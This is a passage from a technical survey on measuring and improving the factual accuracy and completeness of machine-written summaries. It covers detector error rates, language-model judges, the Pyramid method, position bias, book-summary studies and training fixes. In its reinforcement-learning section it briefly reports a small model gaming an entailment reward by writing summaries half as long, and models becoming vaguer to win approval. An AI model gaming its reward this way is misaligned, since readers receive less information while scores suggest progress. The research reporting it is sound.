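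Even an accurate detector can raise many false alarms when errors are rare. Suppose that 100 of 2,000 summary sentences are unsupported, and that a detector correctly classifies 85% of the unsupported sentences and 85% of the supported ones. It catches 85 of the 100 unsupported sentences but also flags 285 of the 1,900 supported ones, so fewer than a quarter of its warnings are correct. A reviewer might accept this many false alarms in a medical summary, but a program that deleted every flagged sentence would remove far more supported sentences than unsupported ones.

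### Bias in language-model judges

Language-model judges can also be biased. A judge with self-preference bias overrates text generated by its own model, which can distort a ranking of summarisers that includes that model. A judge with position bias favours one of two summaries because of where it appears in the prompt. Checking a single summary against its source avoids position bias.

The usual reply is that researchers can exclude a model's verdicts on its own summaries and let several models vote. Excluding those verdicts removes the most direct form of self-preference, though a judge might still favour summaries from closely related models. The more direct remedy for position bias is to ask the judge twice, with the order of the summaries reversed the second time, and accept only a verdict that stays the same.

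Voting helps only if the judges make different mistakes. In the FaithJudge tests, Qwen-2.5-72B, Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4o scored 73.2%, 77.5% and 79.5% separately. If each score were a judge's chance of being right and their mistakes were independent, a majority vote would be right about 86% of the time. The actual vote scored 80.7%, evidently because the three models made many of the same mistakes. That was only slightly better than GPT-4o alone and worse than the single judge o3-mini-high, which scored 84%.

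These figures measure accuracy, not bias, so a panel could still make a ranking fairer without making it much more accurate. *A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models* (Alotaibi, Mughus and Ahmed, 2026) used three judges partly to avoid self-serving verdicts, but did not compare them with a single judge.

### What a perfect checker would still miss

All of these methods check a summary only against its source, so they accept errors copied from the source and reject true additions such as Jean-Claude Juncker's title. Laban and colleagues counted accurate additions as inconsistencies, reasoning that the summarisers of the time were usually wrong when they added something. This reasoning is weaker for summarisers whose additions are more often true. To judge whether an addition is true, a checker has to find the right documents beyond the source.

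A sentence can also be fully supported by the source and still mislead. Suppose a report describes eleven months of falling profits and a small rise in December, and the summary reads "Profits rose in December." The source entails that sentence, and a question about December gets the same answer from both texts. Splitting the summary into separate claims doesn't reveal the omission either, because the sentence makes only one claim, which is true.

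These checks do not penalise omissions, such as the missing eleven months, and may even reward them. In the SummaC example, deleting the faithful sentence about Dana Reed would raise the score from 0.625 to 0.95. QuestEval, another question-answering metric, does test for omissions, because it also takes questions from the source and checks whether they can be answered from the summary. Fabbri and colleagues object that this mixes faithfulness with relevance, because a low score could mean either that the summary is false or that it leaves something out.

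## What summaries leave out

Completeness is harder to score than accuracy because someone first has to decide what a summary should contain, and people disagree about that. *The Pyramid Method* (Nenkova, Passonneau and McKeown, 2007) cites earlier research in which different people chose different sentences to summarise the same text, and the same person chose different sentences on another occasion.

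CS recall uses one journalist's report as the list of important facts, so evaluators don't have to decide which facts matter. The best 2017 network scored 36%, but a second journalist reporting on the same game would probably fall short of 100% too. Every fact on the list counts equally, whether it is the final score or a reserve's rebounds. The list also includes the journalist's mistakes, and a system gets no credit for giving the correct figure instead.

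### Weighting facts by how many people include them

Nenkova and Passonneau introduced the Pyramid method in 2004 to replace the single reference with several. Several people summarise the same documents, and annotators look for information that the summaries share, even if the wording differs. Each piece of information is called a content unit. It is no longer than a clause, and its weight is the number of summaries that contain it. In one example, all six writers mentioned that José Ignacio López had left General Motors for Volkswagen, so that unit has a weight of 6. Only three dated the move to March 1993, so the date has a weight of 3. The method is named after the shape of the weights, since a few units usually have high weights and a great many have a weight of 1.

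To score a new summary, annotators find the units it contains and add up their weights. With $n$ human summaries, and $D_i$ for the number of units of weight $i$ in the new summary, the total is

$$D = \sum_{i=1}^{n} i \, D_i$$

The score divides $D$ by the highest total that a summary with $X$ units could reach. Such a summary would use up the heaviest units first. If $|T_i|$ is the number of units of weight $i$ in the pyramid, and $j$ is the lowest weight the ideal summary has to use, then

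$$\text{Max}(X) = \sum_{i=j+1}^{n} i\,|T_i| + j\Big(X - \sum_{i=j+1}^{n} |T_i|\Big)$$

The original version of the score sets $X$ to the number of units in the summary under test. The modified version uses the average number in the human summaries. Suppose that four people's summaries produce this pyramid, and that a system's summary contains four of its units and nothing else:

| Weight | Units in the pyramid | Units in the system's summary |
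|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 0 |
| 1 | 7 | 1 |

The summary's total is 8 + 3 + 1 = 12. The best four units would total 14, so the original score is 12/14, or 0.86. The human summaries average eight units, and the best eight would total 23, so the modified score is 12/23, or 0.52. The original score is close to precision, since it rewards a short summary for choosing well. The modified score also penalises the summary for containing less than the average human summary. Unweighted recall would be only 4/16, or 0.25, because it gives the seven facts that only one person mentioned the same weight as the two that everyone mentioned.

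Nenkova and colleagues also measured how much a score depends on who wrote the references. They collected ten summaries for each of three sets of news articles and scored some of them against pyramids built from the others. With a single reference, one summary's score ranged from about 0.3 to nearly 0.8, depending on who wrote the reference. The researchers then compared pairs of summaries, treating the result from a nine-reference pyramid as correct. Pyramids built from one reference gave the wrong result 35% of the time, compared with 14% for four references and 10% for five. The researchers recommend using four or five references.

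RotoWire mostly provides one reference per game, so CS recall is a poor guide to any individual summary. Averaging it over hundreds of games is safer for comparing systems, because much of the variation between writers cancels out.

The Pyramid method is labour-intensive, because several people have to write summaries before the annotators can start. It also assumes that these writers are equally good at summarising. Content outside the pyramid has a weight of zero, so a fabricated claim lowers the modified score no more than a true but trivial detail does.

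### Key facts

Song, Su and colleagues (2024), in *FineSurE*, hand most of this work to a language model. They start from a list of key facts, each a short sentence that conveys one piece of information and names at most two or three entities. One prompt has the model look for errors in every summary sentence. Another has it match each key fact with the sentences that convey it. If $S$ is the set of summary sentences and $K$ the set of key facts, the three scores are

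$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{|S_{\text{correct}}|}{|S|} \qquad \text{completeness} = \frac{|K_{\text{matched}}|}{|K|} \qquad \text{conciseness} = \frac{|S_{\text{matched}}|}{|S|}$$

Here $S_{\text{correct}}$ contains the sentences without errors, $K_{\text{matched}}$ the key facts that the summary conveys, and $S_{\text{matched}}$ the sentences that convey at least one of them. In the researchers' illustration, one of three sentences is free of errors but the summary conveys three of the four key facts, so its faithfulness is 33% and its completeness is 75%. A sentence can convey a key fact and get another detail wrong, so measuring completeness or conciseness cannot replace checking accuracy, as *Learning to Control Summaries with Score Ranking* (2026) also notes.

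Unlike the Pyramid method, this calculation gives all key facts the same weight, so the score depends heavily on who writes the list. Song and colleagues prefer people to write it, but use a language model if necessary. They tested both options on news summaries by 25 systems. For individual summaries, completeness scores correlated with human judgements at 0.69 using lists written by people and 0.57 using GPT-4's lists, compared with 0.48 for ROUGE-1. For ranking the 25 systems, the correlations were 0.95 with lists written by people and 0.91 with GPT-4's. Machine-written lists therefore seem good enough for comparing systems, but less suitable for judging a single summary.

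However, they don't remove the original difficulty. When the automatic method takes its key facts from the reference summary, one writer's choices are still the standard.

### Comparing accuracy with completeness

Suppose a source has ten key facts. Summary A has four sentences, all supported by the source, and covers four of the facts. Summary B has ten sentences, nine of them supported, and covers eight.

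| | Summary A | Summary B |
|---|---|---|
| Supported sentences | 4 of 4 | 9 of 10 |
| Sentence-level faithfulness | 100% | 90% |
| Key facts covered | 4 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Completeness | 40% | 80% |

A scores higher on faithfulness, but a summary of one true sentence would score just as high. B scores higher on completeness, and adding ten invented sentences to it would not change that.

Ranking summaries A and B requires deciding how bad an error is compared with an omission. A leaves out six key facts, while B leaves out two and contains one unsupported sentence. If every omission does the same harm, B is better unless its unsupported sentence does more harm than four omissions. It probably doesn't for someone deciding whether to read an article, but an invented drug allergy in a medical summary might well. Combining the percentages into an F1 score gives 0.57 for A and 0.85 for B, but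 this applies one particular weighting of errors against omissions without justifying it.

The result also changes if some facts matter more than others. The ten facts could have Pyramid weights of 4, 4, 3, 3, 2, 2, 1, 1, 1 and 1, which add up to 22. If A covers the four heaviest facts and B misses only the two heaviest, both summaries cover a total weight of 14, so B is no longer more complete.

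Real systems show the same conflict. Song and colleagues scored eight language models from 2023 and 2024 on their summaries of 100 news articles. GPT-3.5 Turbo was the most faithful, GPT-4 Turbo the most complete and GPT-4o the most concise.

### Length limits and typical content

The simplest cause of omission is lack of space. A summary with room for five facts cannot report ten, however good the system is.

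A tight length limit can also force a trade-off between accuracy and coverage. In *Decoupling Generation and Selection for Budget-Constrained Faithful Summarization* (Wang, Wang and Xu, 2026), a model wrote several summaries of the same source, and a second program chose a limited number of sentences from all of them, favouring those that were relevant, well supported and not repetitive. With Llama-3-8B on groups of news articles, the score from the MiniCheck detector rose from 60 to 83, but overlap with the reference summaries fell. Some of that drop may reflect missing content that the reference writers thought important. It may also reflect only different wording, and human raters found the selected summaries more relevant.

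Lack of space does not fully explain these omissions. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* compared human summaries with those of five 2026 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on material that included very long documents. The human summaries were shorter relative to their sources, yet raters judged them more informative. The same raters found the GPT and Claude summaries more coherent than the human ones, so a reader who judges a summary by how well it reads could easily miss what it leaves out.

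Training is another likely cause of omissions, because the loss favours typical content. Nearly every basketball report names the top scorer, and hardly any mentions a power cut. A network trained on such reports therefore gives a sentence about a power cut a low probability, even when a power cut decided the game. Attention also keeps no record of what the text has covered, which coverage mechanisms are meant to provide.

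### Content in the middle of long inputs

In question-answering experiments in 2023, language models did best when the relevant passage was near the beginning or end of a long input. In *On Context Utilization in Summarization with Large Language Models*, Ravaut, Sun and colleagues (2023) looked for the same pattern in summaries by six models, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, on ten datasets. They matched each summary to the source sentences whose wording was closest. Far more of the matches came from the first and last tenths of the input than from the parts between.

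Favouring the start of a source does not necessarily mean that the models missed anything, because many sources put their most important content first. But the models also took more from the opening fifth of the source than human writers did, even on short articles that they could process in full. Flan-UL2 was an exception on XSum, where its choice of content closely followed the journalists'. Its training data apparently included XSum, which suggests that models can learn which parts of a source to use from the summaries they train on.

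A controlled test by Ravaut and colleagues gives stronger evidence. They placed one relevant news article among four irrelevant ones, labelled each as relevant or irrelevant, and asked for a summary of only the relevant one. Scores fell noticeably when that article was neither first nor last. GPT-3.5, as judge, rated the summaries about equally coherent wherever the article appeared, but less informative when it was in the middle.

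In another test, the researchers replaced the middle five of seven scientific abstracts with unrelated ones. A 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 kept 98% of its average score, and the researchers concluded that models largely ignore the middle. However, the model also kept 98% when it received only the first and last abstracts, so the middle ones may have added little that the scores could detect.

They also assembled 225 long documents in which the important content began at least 1,200 words in. The models did worse on these than on ordinary documents. Summarising each block of text separately and then merging the results improved summaries of scientific papers but made other summaries worse.

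#### Faithfulness by position

A model might also cover the middle of a source but describe it less accurately. Wan, Vig and colleagues (2024) tested this on six datasets in *On Positional Bias of Faithfulness for Long-form Summarization*. They first had to separate faithfulness from coverage. Suppose each of a summary's five sentences is perfectly faithful to a different document. The summary would appear only 20% faithful to any one document, because the other four sentences draw on the other documents. The researchers therefore compared every sentence with all the documents and kept its highest score.

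On four of the datasets, most models were less faithful to the middle documents than to those at either end. The researchers then reordered the documents for GPT-4o, putting the most important one first, in the middle or last:

| Dataset | First | Middle | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific abstracts (MultiXScience) | 67.6 | 62.1 | 68.2 |
| News articles (MultiNews) | 90.0 | 89.0 | 90.6 |
| Medical papers (PubMed) | 92.6 | 93.4 | 92.2 |
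| 100 documents at once (SummHay) | 62.7 | 66.5 | 84.6 |

The middle was clearly the worst position only for the scientific abstracts. With 100 documents, the last position was best by a wide margin, which Wan and colleagues attribute to models concentrating on the end of very long inputs. Position evidently matters, but no single position is bad for every task. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) similarly reports, in its review of earlier work, that the effect varied with the model, input length and task.

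How the models work is probably part of the explanation. *Position Bias Correction is Insufficient for One-Pass Attention Sorting* (2026) cites research that found unusually high attention to both ends of the input, whether or not the words there were relevant. *Self-Describing Structured Data with Dual-Layer Guidance* (2026) describes a proof that the usual design favours the beginning of the input. In that design, each word can attend only to earlier ones, so the first words influence the processing of everything after them.

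#### Newer models

Current models have much less trouble than earlier ones finding a fact in the middle of their input. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li et al., 2026) gave models 20 documents, only one of which contained the answer to a question, and varied that document's position. For English questions, the gap between the best and worst positions was 2.1 percentage points for GPT-5.2 and 2.7 for DeepSeek-V4. GPT-3.5 had lost more than 20 points in the original experiments. Results varied even less with position when models reasoned before answering.

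These results make it doubtful that the large position effects reported in 2023 apply to current systems. But a question specifies what to look for, whereas a summariser has to identify the important facts itself, so a model that can find any fact on request may still leave an important one out of a summary.

### Omissions in summaries of books

Judging what a book summary has missed requires knowing the book. For *FABLES*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2024) recruited 14 people who had already read one or more of 26 novels published in 2023 or 2024. The novels were recent, so the models were unlikely to have seen them, or other people's summaries of them, in training. The novels averaged about 121,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and the summaries about 600, a ratio of roughly 200 to 1.

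Five models each summarised every book in sections and merged the results. GPT-4 split the 130 summaries into 3,158 claims, and the readers judged each claim and then commented on the summary as a whole. The work took about 11 hours per book.

| Model | Claims judged faithful | Summaries criticised for omissions | Summaries praised as comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 90.9% | 52.0% | 54.2% |
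| GPT-4 | 78.2% | 65.4% | 38.5% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 77.6% | 80.8% | 30.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 71.5% | 84.6% | 15.4% |
| Mixtral | 68.7% | 65.4% | 34.6% |

Claude 3 Opus did best on both accuracy and omissions, yet readers found something important missing from half of its summaries. Among the other models, accuracy and omissions were only weakly related. GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo were equally faithful, but readers criticised GPT-4 Turbo's summaries for omissions more often. The difference is four books out of 26, so it could be due to chance. Still, GPT-4 Turbo read 100,000 tokens at a time and GPT-4 only about 2,000, so this comparison gives no evidence that reading more of a book at once prevents omissions.

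Readers complained most often about missing events, which affected between a third and two-thirds of each model's summaries. GPT-4 Turbo and Mixtral left out a crucial character in 23% of theirs. Readers also found vague or generic statements in 38.5% of the summaries by GPT-3.5 Turbo and Mixtral, as one would expect from models that default to typical content.

At least a fifth of Claude 3 Opus's summaries gave too much space to the end of the book and too little to the beginning. Ravaut and colleagues found the opposite bias, towards openings, but the Claude 3 Opus result is consistent with GPT-4o's results on 100 documents.

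The omission figures are less precise than the claim counts. They come from free-form comments, and Kim and colleagues recorded only whether a summary had an omission of a given type, so a summary missing one event counts the same as one missing ten. Only one reader assessed each book's summaries, so the figures also depend on one person's view of what mattered, which is the same problem as relying on a single reference summary.

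### When an omission makes a true summary misleading

Most omissions only leave the reader less informed. An omission misleads when it lets the reader draw a conclusion that the full source rules out.

In a hypothetical report on a drug trial, nine of the ten key facts describe the trial's design and the drug's benefits. The tenth is that the researchers stopped the trial after two patients died. A summary containing only the first nine facts is 100% faithful and 90% complete, but it could lead a reader to think the drug is safe. A summary that reads only "A company has tested a new migraine drug" would not mislead readers, although it is at most 10% complete.

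Pyramid weights help only a little. If all four human writers mention the deaths and each of the other facts has a weight of 2, the misleading summary still covers 18 of the 22 points, or 82%. These scores add up the facts but don't account for how the deaths change the meaning of the other nine.

Omissions are riskiest where sources disagree. If four articles report that a treatment works and another reports that it failed in a larger trial, a summary that leaves out the failure falsely suggests a consensus. A summariser that neglects the middle of its input could leave it out just because of the order of the articles. Reasoning may help. Li and colleagues examined 65 questions on which DeepSeek-V3.2 did better with reasoning than without it. In 38% of the cases they analysed, the version without reasoning had failed to reconcile conflicting documents.

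To detect a misleading omission, a checker would have to work out what a reader is likely to conclude from the summary and then test that conclusion against the source. What the reader concludes depends partly on what they asked for. If a summary of a clinical trial doesn't mention deaths, a doctor who asked for the results would probably take the omission as evidence of safety, but one who asked only how the trial was designed would not.

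## Changes to models meant to make summaries accurate

Researchers have tried to prevent errors by having models plan the content before writing, redesigning the network, changing its training, and selecting or correcting its output. Most of these changes raised accuracy scores, but some did so partly by making models copy more of the source or include less detail.

### Planning before writing

The 2017 basketball networks chose their facts as they wrote. Puduppully, Dong and Lapata (2018), in *Data-to-Text Generation with Content Selection and Planning*, separated the two jobs, as the rule-based programs of the 1990s had done. Theirs is the planning system whose errors Thomson and Reiter later counted by hand. The network first produces a plan $z$, an ordered list of records from the table $x$, and then writes the summary $y$ from it:

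$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_z p(z \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, z)$$

Adding up every possible plan would be impractical, so the network searches for one probable plan and then for a probable text based on it. It works in three steps:

1. **Weighing the records.** A gate compares each record with all the others and strengthens or weakens its vector. A player's shooting figures, for example, matter more if the player scored many points.
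2. **Planning.** The planner picks one record at a time, and each choice depends on the earlier ones.
3. **Writing.** An encoder-decoder reads the plan and writes the summary, copying values only from the planned records.

RotoWire contains no plans for a model to learn from, so the researchers ran an extractor like the one used to compute RG on the human summaries and used the records it found, in order, as training plans.

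On the test games, the planning system beat the corrected scores of the 2017 system on every measure:

| Measure | 2017 system | Planning system | Template |
|---|---|---|---|
| RG precision | 74.80% | 87.47% | 99.94% |
| RG count | 23.72 | 34.28 | 54.23 |
| CS precision | 29.49% | 34.18% | 26.99% |
| CS recall | 36.18% | 51.22% | 58.16% |
| CO | 15.42% | 18.58% | 14.92% |
| BLEU | 14.19 | 16.50 | 8.46 |

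Some of the gain in CS recall comes from reporting more facts. But CS precision rose too, so the system's selection of facts also moved closer to the human writers' selection. Tests on the development games suggest the planner contributed more than the gate. RG precision rose from 75.1% to 80.6% with the gate alone, and from 75.1% to 84.9% with the planner alone.

Puduppully and colleagues also tested how much depends on the choice of facts. On the development games, they replaced the network's own plan with the one extracted from the human summary:

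| Measure | Network's own plan | Human writer's plan |
|---|---|---|
| RG precision | 87.51% | 89.21% |
| CS precision | 33.52% | 88.52% |
| CS recall | 51.21% | 85.84% |
| CO | 18.57% | 78.51% |
| BLEU | 16.19 | 24.11 |

With the human plan, the network reported most of what the journalist had reported, in much the same order, so its omissions came mainly from the planner rather than the writing step. These figures are somewhat inflated because the same extractor made the plans and scored the text. RG precision, however, rose by less than two points, and even with a plan of real records, about one extracted fact in ten did not match the table. Some of these mismatches are the extractor's mistakes, but better content selection evidently does little to make the sentences accurate.

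Human ratings showed a smaller improvement than RG. Raters checked sentences from 30 games against the tables and counted 0.90 contradictions per sentence for the planning system, 1.09 for the 2017 system and 0.28 for human summaries. The planning system's sentences also contained more facts, so the share of facts that were wrong fell further, from about 25% to 16%, compared with 9% for human writers. Both networks had significantly more contradictions than the human summaries, but no significant difference between the two networks was reported. Raters also counted 0.21 contradictions per sentence for the template, which takes its statistics straight from the table, so some of the contradictions must be the raters' own errors.

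A plan cannot supply a figure that no record contains. One of the planning system's summaries, of the Golden State Warriors' 104–88 win over the Boston Celtics, correctly says that two Boston players scored 18 and 17 points. It then says the rest of the Celtics combined for "just seven points", when they must have scored 53. The writing step had no record of that total to copy. The same summary also contains a copying error, which attributes the Celtics' six wins and six losses to the Warriors.

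### Redesigning the network

Articles pose a different copying problem, because the decoder has to reproduce names and rare words from running text. *Get To The Point* (See, Liu and Manning, 2017) found that an ordinary encoder-decoder often replaced an uncommon word with a more common one. One article reported that Muhammadu Buhari, Nigeria's new president, was confident that his administration could "thwart criminals", but the network wrote that the administration would "destabilize nigeria's economy".

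Their pointer-generator adds a copying route, much like the conditional copy model for basketball tables. At each step it calculates $q_t$, the probability of generating a word from the vocabulary instead of copying one. The attention weights $\alpha_{ti}$ serve as the copying probabilities:

$$p(y_t = w) = (1 - q_t) \sum_{i:\, x_i = w} \alpha_{ti} \;+\; q_t\, v_t(w)$$

The sum covers every place where the word $w$ occurs in the article, and $v_t(w)$ is the word's probability when the network generates from the vocabulary. If $q_t$ is 0.2 and the network places 0.7 of its attention on "thwart", copying alone gives that word a probability of 0.56, however rare it was in the training data.

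The pointer-generator still tended to repeat itself, so the researchers added a coverage mechanism. It keeps a running total $u_{ti}$ of the attention that each source word has received, and training penalises the network for returning to the same words:

$$u_{ti} = \sum_{t' < t} \alpha_{t'i} \qquad\quad \text{loss}_t = -\log p(y_t) + \lambda \sum_i \min(\alpha_{ti}, u_{ti})$$

The constant $\lambda$, set to 1, controls the strength of the penalty. If a source word has already received a total attention of 0.9 and the decoder gives it another 0.6, the penalty adds 0.6 to the loss. A word that the decoder has never attended to adds nothing. The coverage mechanism therefore discourages repetition but, despite its name, does not penalise the network for skipping an important passage.

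The ordinary network scored 31.3 ROUGE-1 on CNN/DailyMail. Adding copying raised the score to 36.4, and adding coverage as well raised it to 39.5. Using the article's first three sentences as the summary scored 40.3. Coverage almost eliminated repetition, and the extra training it needed took about 1% of the total training time.

See and colleagues judged accuracy by reading examples, and reported that the pointer-generator almost always copied factual details correctly. In one of their own examples, however, the model without coverage produced a summary in which Buhari plans to fight corruption "in the northeast part of nigeria". The article describes corruption as a national problem and places only the violence in the northeast. Almost every word of the phrase is in the article, but the network joined the end of one sentence to the start of another. The later human studies also found errors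 in some of the pointer-generator's CNN/DailyMail summaries and in most of its XSum summaries.

#### Conditioning on extracted facts

Cao and colleagues tried to prevent such wrong combinations by giving the network a list of who did what. A program extracts triples of subject, verb and object from the source sentence. About 15% of sentences yield no triples, so a grammatical parser adds shorter pairs, such as a subject and its verb. The program joins these into brief "fact descriptions", for example "taiwan share prices opened lower tuesday". One encoder reads the sentence and another reads the descriptions. A gate then combines their context vectors, $c^x_t$ and $c^r_t$, where $\odot$ multiplies the vectors element by element:

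$$c_t = g_t \odot c^x_t + (1 - g_t) \odot c^r_t$$

After training, the gate $g_t$ averaged 0.415, so the network relied slightly more on the fact descriptions than on the sentence.

For the sentence about Bosnian refugees, the descriptions included "repatriation was postponed friday". The new model wrote "repatriation of bosnian moslems postponed", whereas the ordinary network had written that the Muslims themselves were postponed. The reported 80% reduction in fake summaries is the fall from 27 to 6 in the sample of 100, so its exact size is uncertain. The task was also easier than summarising a whole article, because each source was a single sentence.

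Making summaries more accurate sometimes meant leaving out content. For example, a sentence about the space shuttle Atlantis yielded two long facts, that it had separated from the Mir space station and that this followed three days of tests, but the model used only the first.

### Changing the training

Many references contain unsupported details, so an obvious remedy is to remove those references from the training data. Wang raised RG precision by a few points by cleaning RotoWire. In *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023) tried filtering for article summarisation. They trained the language model T5 on only the 60% of XSum training pairs in which an entailment classifier judged that the article entailed the reference. The classifier accepted 75% of the resulting model's summaries, compared with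 64% without filtering. Human raters found 31% of the summaries fully supported, compared with 27%, a difference well within the margin of error.

Kang and Hashimoto (2020), in *Improved Natural Language Generation via Loss Truncation*, filtered references without a separate classifier. They checked 300 Gigaword headlines by hand and found that 35% contained facts missing from the source sentence. One headline, for example, placed a Microsoft announcement on a Thursday, though the source sentence gave no day. Such details are hard to predict, and these headlines had an average loss of 34.3, compared with 20.5 for the others. Loss truncation makes use of this difference:

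1. Train the network in the usual way, so that its losses become informative.
2. Keep a record of the losses on the last 10,000 examples.
3. Continue training, but skip any example whose loss is above a chosen percentile.

Raters gave the resulting headlines a mean factuality score of 3.79, compared with 3.51 for ordinary training with beam search and 3.63 for the human headlines. However, the researchers combined truncation with a second change, in which the program generated many headlines for each source and picked one at random from the most probable tenth. They did not test this selection step on an ordinarily trained network, so it may account for part of the improvement. A high loss can also indicate an accurate but unusual phrase, which truncation would discard along with invented details.

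#### Rewards from people and from classifiers

Training can also reward good summaries directly. Stiennon and colleagues (2020) collected people's comparisons of summaries and trained a reward model to predict which ones they would prefer. They then trained the summariser to produce summaries that the reward model scored highly, and repeated the process with comparisons of its new output. Roit and colleagues point out that these comparisons are expensive to collect and that each new task needs its own. The reward also combines every quality of a summary in a single number, so a summary with an unsupported detail could still score highly because readers like how full and fluent it is.

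Roit and colleagues replaced the human preferences with the entailment classifier. The summariser writes a complete summary $y$ of an article $x$ and receives the reward

$$(1-\beta)\,\log P(\text{entailed} \mid x, y) \;-\; \beta\,\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

Here $\pi$ is the model being trained and $\pi_0$ is the original summariser. The second term penalises summaries that $\pi$ writes much more often than $\pi_0$ does, which helps stop $\pi$ from learning to write uninformative text that the classifier happens to accept.

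The weight $\beta$ sets the balance between the two terms. Suppose a change of wording raises the entailment probability from 0.5 to 0.9, but the new model is ten times as likely as the original to write the new wording. With $\beta = 0.1$, the change gains 0.53 from the first term and loses 0.23 from the second, so it is worthwhile. With $\beta = 0.2$, the gain and the loss almost cancel out.

The researchers tested both weights on XSum. Three raters judged each of 100 summaries per system:

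| Training | Accepted by the classifier | Supported, according to raters | Salient | Concise | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 63.9% | 27.3% | 61.6% | 35.0% | 21.7 |
| Filtered references | 74.5% | 31.3% | 61.3% | 34.3% | 20.7 |
| Entailment reward, $\beta = 0.2$ | 83.2% | 39.0% | 70.6% | 45.3% | 20.1 |
| Entailment reward, $\beta = 0.1$ | 94.7% | 56.6% | 78.0% | 61.0% | 17.7 |
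| BBC journalists' references | – | 23.6% | 62.6% | 30.3% | – |

The reward roughly doubled the share of summaries that raters found fully supported. It was far more effective than filtering, although both methods used the same classifier. But the classifier accepted 95% of the best system's summaries, while the raters accepted only 57%. The training had mainly corrected errors the classifier could detect. Raters rejected 39 of the 100 summaries by majority vote, and 28 of these contained a small addition such as a name, number or job title. The classifier had accepted most of these additions. One summary called Kevin O'Malley the Irish ambassador, which was true but not in the article.

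The model also made fewer unsupported claims by being less specific. The researchers examined 60 summaries for which the classifier's label changed during training, usually from unsupported to supported. In 27 of them, the model had dropped a detail, such as the reason for an arrest. In another 13, it had used a broader phrase, such as saying that astronauts "returned to Earth" instead of "landed in Florida". Raters still found the new summaries more salient, so the missing details were probably minor. The same method failed with a much smaller model, which learned to earn the reward by writing summaries half as long as the references.

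The classifier accepted 99.4% of the entailment-trained model's summaries of Reddit posts, compared with 94.6% for Stiennon's model and 94.1% for a model with ordinary training. The entailment-trained model had an advantage because its reward came from the same classifier. Its lead was about three points on a separate question-answering score. Summaries from Stiennon's model were also about ten words longer, which gave them more opportunities for error. The comparison doesn't include Stiennon's model before the human feedback, so it can't show whether the feedback made that model more or less faithful.

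### Selecting and correcting the output

A system can also write several summaries and keep the best, which researchers call reranking. The result depends on how the system defines "best". Wang and colleagues compared two rerankers, SimCLS and SummaReranker, with ordinary BART summaries of CNN/DailyMail articles. Both rerankers scored higher than BART on ROUGE-1, at about 47 against 44, but lower on the detector MiniCheck, at 83 and 94 against 95.

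Revision systems instead edit a finished summary. *The Factual Inconsistency Problem in Abstractive Text Summarization* (2021), a survey, lists SpanFact as an early example. FactEdit, a later system, scored 94.8 on MiniCheck in the tests by Wang and colleagues, about the same as unedited BART. This is a weak test of revision because BART's summaries already scored so highly that there was little left to correct.

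#### Choosing sentences from several drafts

Wang and colleagues proposed choosing single sentences from several drafts, so that one false sentence does not rule out a whole summary. Each candidate sentence $i$ gets a score $u_i$ for its relevance and its support in the source, and each pair gets a score $R_{ij}$ for overlap. With $z_i = 1$ for a chosen sentence and 0 otherwise, the basic version of the selector looks for the set with the highest value of

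$$\sum_i u_i z_i - \gamma \sum_{i<j} R_{ij}\, z_i z_j$$

up to a maximum number of sentences. Suppose the limit is two, $\gamma$ is 0.5, and the drafts for the invented basketball game contain three sentences:

- "Northport beat Eastvale" has a score of 0.9.
- "Northport won 102–95" has a score of 0.85.
- "Dana Reed scored 31 points" has a score of 0.6.

If the first two sentences overlap by 0.8 and the third overlaps with neither, the first two are worth 1.35 together, and the first and third are worth 1.5. The selector therefore keeps the score for Reed and drops the repetition. It then puts the chosen sentences in their source order, without rewriting them.

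The main system used a related formula that also rewards variety. With Llama-3-8B on groups of news articles, it raised the FaithLens score from 69 to 95, and the MiniCheck score also rose. On single CNN/DailyMail articles, only the MiniCheck score rose, from 76 to 88, while the FaithLens score stayed at 99. Because the selector favours sentences with high automatic support scores, some of the gains may come from similarities between those scores and the two detectors.

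Human judges found a more modest improvement. In 100 comparisons on CNN/DailyMail, annotators preferred the selected summary 61 times and the direct one 26 times. The average rating for consistency with the source rose from 4.03 to 4.47 out of 5, while coherence fell slightly. Only one person judged each pair, so there is no measure of agreement between annotators. The method also needs more computation, since the model has to write several drafts, and it can't recover a fact that every draft left out.

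#### Filling in values from the data

When the source is a table, a program can insert its values into the summary. In *Towards verifiable text generation with symbolic references*, Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues (2023) prompted GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to write the name of a table field wherever a value belonged. A program then replaced each field name with the value from the table. The model can also write a calculation, such as adding the scores from the first two quarters to get the half-time score. None of the 2017 networks could do this explicitly.

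On 20 RotoWire games, more than 99.5% of these references pointed to the right field. A simple program that searched finished summaries for matching values got only 35% to 46% right, because the same number often appears in several records. The text with references matched the human reports slightly less well than ordinary output. With one example in the prompt, GPT-4's BLEU score was 9.1 for ordinary output, 7.0 with references, and 8.3 when the model first wrote ordinary text and then inserted the references.

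Torroba Hennigen and colleagues also asked 60 people to check summaries, some of which contained a planted error. When readers could see the source of each number, they took 20% less time but found no more errors. Even when a number comes straight from the table, the words around it can be wrong. For example, a summary can correctly give a player 28 points but falsely call that total a "game-high".

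### The objection that models only copy more

A summariser can become more faithful without getting any better at writing, just by copying more of the source. Durmus and colleagues examined this connection before they built FEQA. They left out sentences that systems had copied whole or as a continuous fragment, and had people judge 200 of the remaining meaningful sentences from each system. As a measure of new wording, they used the share of three-word sequences that do not occur in the article:

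| System | Dataset | New three-word sequences | Faithfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointer-generator | CNN/DailyMail | 13% | 70% |
| Bottom-up | CNN/DailyMail | 42% | 64% |
| FastRL | CNN/DailyMail | 50% | 68% |
| Pretrained transformer | CNN/DailyMail | 39% | 95% |
| Pointer-generator | XSum | 97% | 40% |
| Convolutional network | XSum | 99% | 39% |
| Pretrained transformer | XSum | 98% | 61% |

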